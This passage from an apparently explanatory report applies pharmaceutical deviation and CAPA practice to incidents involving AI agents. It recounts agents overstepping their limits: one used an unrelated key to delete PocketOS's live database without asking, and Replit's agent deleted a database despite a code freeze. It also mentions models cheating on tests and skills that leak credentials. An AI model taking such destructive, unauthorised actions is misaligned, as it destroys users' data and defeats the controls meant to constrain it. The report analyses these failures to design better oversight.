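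This result supports giving an AI team something like a Qualified Person, since the safety lead had a clear responsibility and the power to act on it. It is weaker support for an independent quality unit, because that lead was a coder on the same team and ran on the same model. The experiment also measured how agents traded safety against cost, not whether they could grade a departure correctly.

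The results may not apply to other models or tasks. They come only from Claude models, and in a second programming task, a news recommendation system, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well.

Drapeau gives another reason not to rely on a second agent, which is that it may have the same blind spots as the first if both depend on the same model or data. Drapeau presents this as an inference from existing quality principles, since current GMP rules don't specify how to divide duties between agents.

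A company can avoid the problem by having people classify the departures, but those people also need some independence from one another. In the Agent Incident Registry, a second person checked every record after seeing the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the two would have agreed on their own. To measure this, a company would have to hide the first reviewer's grade from the second.

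### Many copies with the same fault

A cluster of missed blood tests suggests a common cause, because unrelated lapses seldom occur so close together. Copies of one AI model share the same faults, but their errors may not appear as a cluster. If a model tends to misread a certain kind of folder, it could make the same mistake at hundreds of companies in a week, and each company might record one isolated error.

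There is little direct evidence that this happens. Claude models were involved in the deletion of Baude's notes, the 48,000 project files and, in April 2026, the database of a company called PocketOS. These events are consistent with a shared weakness but don't prove one. The tasks were different, Claude has many users, and newspapers seldom report cases where an AI agent deletes nothing.

Add-ons for AI agents, usually called skills, show the same departures repeatedly. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* found 250,706 mismatches in 49,943 skills and sorted about two-thirds of the mismatches into 137 groups. The largest group contained 11,870 cases of skills sending passwords or similar credentials over a network without disclosing it. Skills are separate pieces of software, so this isn't evidence about copies of a model. But it raises the question of whether to count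 11,870 deviations or one deviation that occurred 11,870 times, and copies would raise the same question.

The Agent Incident Registry and FDA have differed on whether one record can cover several affected items. The registry gives a campaign one record however many items it affected, but FDA objected when Catalent Indiana opened one record for two abandoned media fills. A company with many copies of an AI system probably needs to count both the faults it has to fix and the pieces of work they may have spoiled.

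After one serious departure, a company could review the other jobs done by the same version of the model, as a factory would review other batches made with a pump that had the wrong seal. Correcting the model could also fix every copy at once, whereas retraining a nurse improves only that nurse's work.

Deciding which jobs to review is harder. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, Mythos Preview had the largest safety gap of any model on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so a model's good record in one kind of work is weak evidence of how it will do in another. Customers also can't see what the model has done elsewhere. Only the developer, or a regulator that receives reports from many companies, could notice that a hundred errors that seemed isolated were the same error.

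### Finding and removing the cause

Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) depends on finding out why a departure happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tracing an incident through a chain of causes that begins with how developers trained and designed the system. Its framework produces hypotheses about causes, which investigators still have to test.

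Asking the AI system why it departed from its instructions may not help. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude attributed its deletion of Baude's files to "my own carelessness". This explanation sounds frank but doesn't identify what to change, and a GMP inspector would recognise it as the equivalent of "human error".

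The cause may also lie partly outside the model. METR thinks that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. An investigator who blamed only the model could miss an instruction that made cheating more likely.

People who make medicines don't always find the cause either. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, reports that corrective actions work inconsistently because investigations often identify only part of the root cause. Under European rules, a company that has investigated properly can give the most likely cause. It would be unfair to demand certainty only when an AI system is involved.

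A company can also reduce the danger without understanding the cause. The pharmacist's review in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* makes a bad recommendation less likely to reach a patient, although it doesn't explain why an AI system detects a drug interaction and then ignores it. In GMP terms, the review is a second system that guards against the fault, and how well it works depends on the pharmacist's attention.

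Corrective actions are easier to test on AI systems than on factory equipment. A company that fits new seals to its pumps may wait six months to learn whether the change worked, but it can give an AI system the same task again that afternoon. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement of agents about 30 times for each model, enough to show that the safety lead helped and that most kinds of review didn't. Few factories could test a corrective action so thoroughly. The results apply only to the version tested, so the company would have to repeat the runs if the supplier changed the model.

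### Seconds instead of days

On 24 April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, was working in a test environment with Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Gizmochina, the agent encountered a mismatch in the account credentials. Without asking what to do, it found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the backups were also lost and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

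The seven-day deadline for reporting a serious breach would not have helped PocketOS during those nine seconds, and neither would a monitor's visit or a quality unit's review of the records before release. The September deletion took 103 seconds, an average of more than 450 files a second.

This objection rests partly on a misunderstanding of what the deadline is for. When a patient receives an overdose, the nurse or investigator has to act at once. The notice, which the regulator may read a week later, helps the regulator decide what should happen next and whether other people are at risk. Factories rely even more on controls that work before anyone writes a report, such as a camera that rejects a wrong carton. A company could likewise take several days to classify an AI system's departures and still block dangerous commands immediately.

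To do that, the company has to assign the command a severity class before it runs. Drapeau recommends not giving an agent permissions it doesn't need, which is more reliable than telling it not to use them. An agent working in a test environment rarely needs permission to delete the live database. If it does need a dangerous permission, the company can require a person to approve each use.

It also matters whether the damage can be undone. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the head of the hosting company helped PocketOS restore data, and Dropbox saved Baude's notes. A factory can hold a doubtful batch in a warehouse because medicines take time to reach patients. Software has no such delay, but a backup that the AI system can't change or delete serves some of the same purpose.

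Fast controls won't catch a pattern that develops slowly, such as an AI system always picking the hottest permitted dryer setting. Someone still has to review the records to find it, and doing so within a few days is soon enough.

### Classifying the Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the system was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The account comes mainly from Lemkin's own posts. Kumar and colleagues add that the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes.

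The event was clearly a deviation, because the agent changed something after someone had said that nothing was to change. The PocketOS case is less clear, because the published accounts don't include the agent's exact instructions. If nobody had told it to stay out of the live system, the deletion might not count as a deviation under a strict reading of "departure from an approved document". It would count under the WHO decision tree, which also includes events that could affect the product without breaking any written rule.

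The Replit deletion wasn't an approved change, because nobody had agreed to it. It wasn't an emergency measure either, since nothing suggests that anyone was in danger. It is harder to say whether it was intentional. SACHRP's distinction depends on whether the person responsible chose the departure. Lemkin didn't, and no one knows whether the agent's processing took the freeze into account when it issued the command. This difficulty doesn't arise under the EU's manufacturing rules, because "unexpected" depends on what the company knew. The first deletion was unexpected, but a second would have been much harder to call unexpected if Lemkin had let the agent continue with the same access.

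Under the ICH definition, the deletion would be an important deviation if the database had belonged to a trial, because losing live data might significantly affect the completeness of the results. The case is easy to classify, whether an AI or a person ran the command.

It is harder to say whether it would be a serious breach. Losing a trial's only database would very likely affect the reliability of its data to a significant degree. But *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that regaining control after the deletion was simple, and Lemkin recovered the data. EMA still counts a breach that has affected participants or data even if it is later repaired, although it is more lenient when staff catch a fault before it reaches anyone. The answer for a trial would therefore depend on whether anyone had relied on the database while it was empty. Lemkin's database held business data, so it also isn't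 obvious who should stand in for the participants. The executives listed in it might have cared about a leak, but the loss of the list was unlikely to harm them.

The severity scales disagree widely about the same event:

| Scale | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| WHO decision tree | Major | It affected something critical to the process but was unlikely to injure anyone |
| PIC/S classes | Major | A required control failed, but no patient was at risk |
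| *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* | Catastrophic | It compromised the integrity of the whole process |
| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | Deviation, the lowest tier | The damage was far below the threshold for a national emergency |

The WHO and PIC/S classes are analogies, since neither body wrote its scale for databases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* does discuss the deletion, but its scale runs up to human extinction, with about $1.4 billion of damage as the threshold for a national-level event. Almost anything that happens to one company will be near the bottom of that scale. A company needs a scale for its own AI systems that distinguishes a deleted database from a misnamed file, and the four operational levels are much more useful for that.

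An inspector would probably be more interested in the arrangement that allowed the command than in the command itself. The freeze was an instruction, and the agent could still change the live database while the freeze was in force. That looks like a major deficiency, because the control depended on the agent obeying it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

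Separating the development copy from the live one is a far better corrective action than another instruction, because an agent working on the development copy can't delete the live one by mistake. But the separation doesn't explain why the agent ignored the freeze, and nobody has published a root cause. A factory without a root cause could justify continuing to operate with the new barrier in place, but it would struggle to certify a batch affected by the original fault, because the MHRA Inspectorate requires one.
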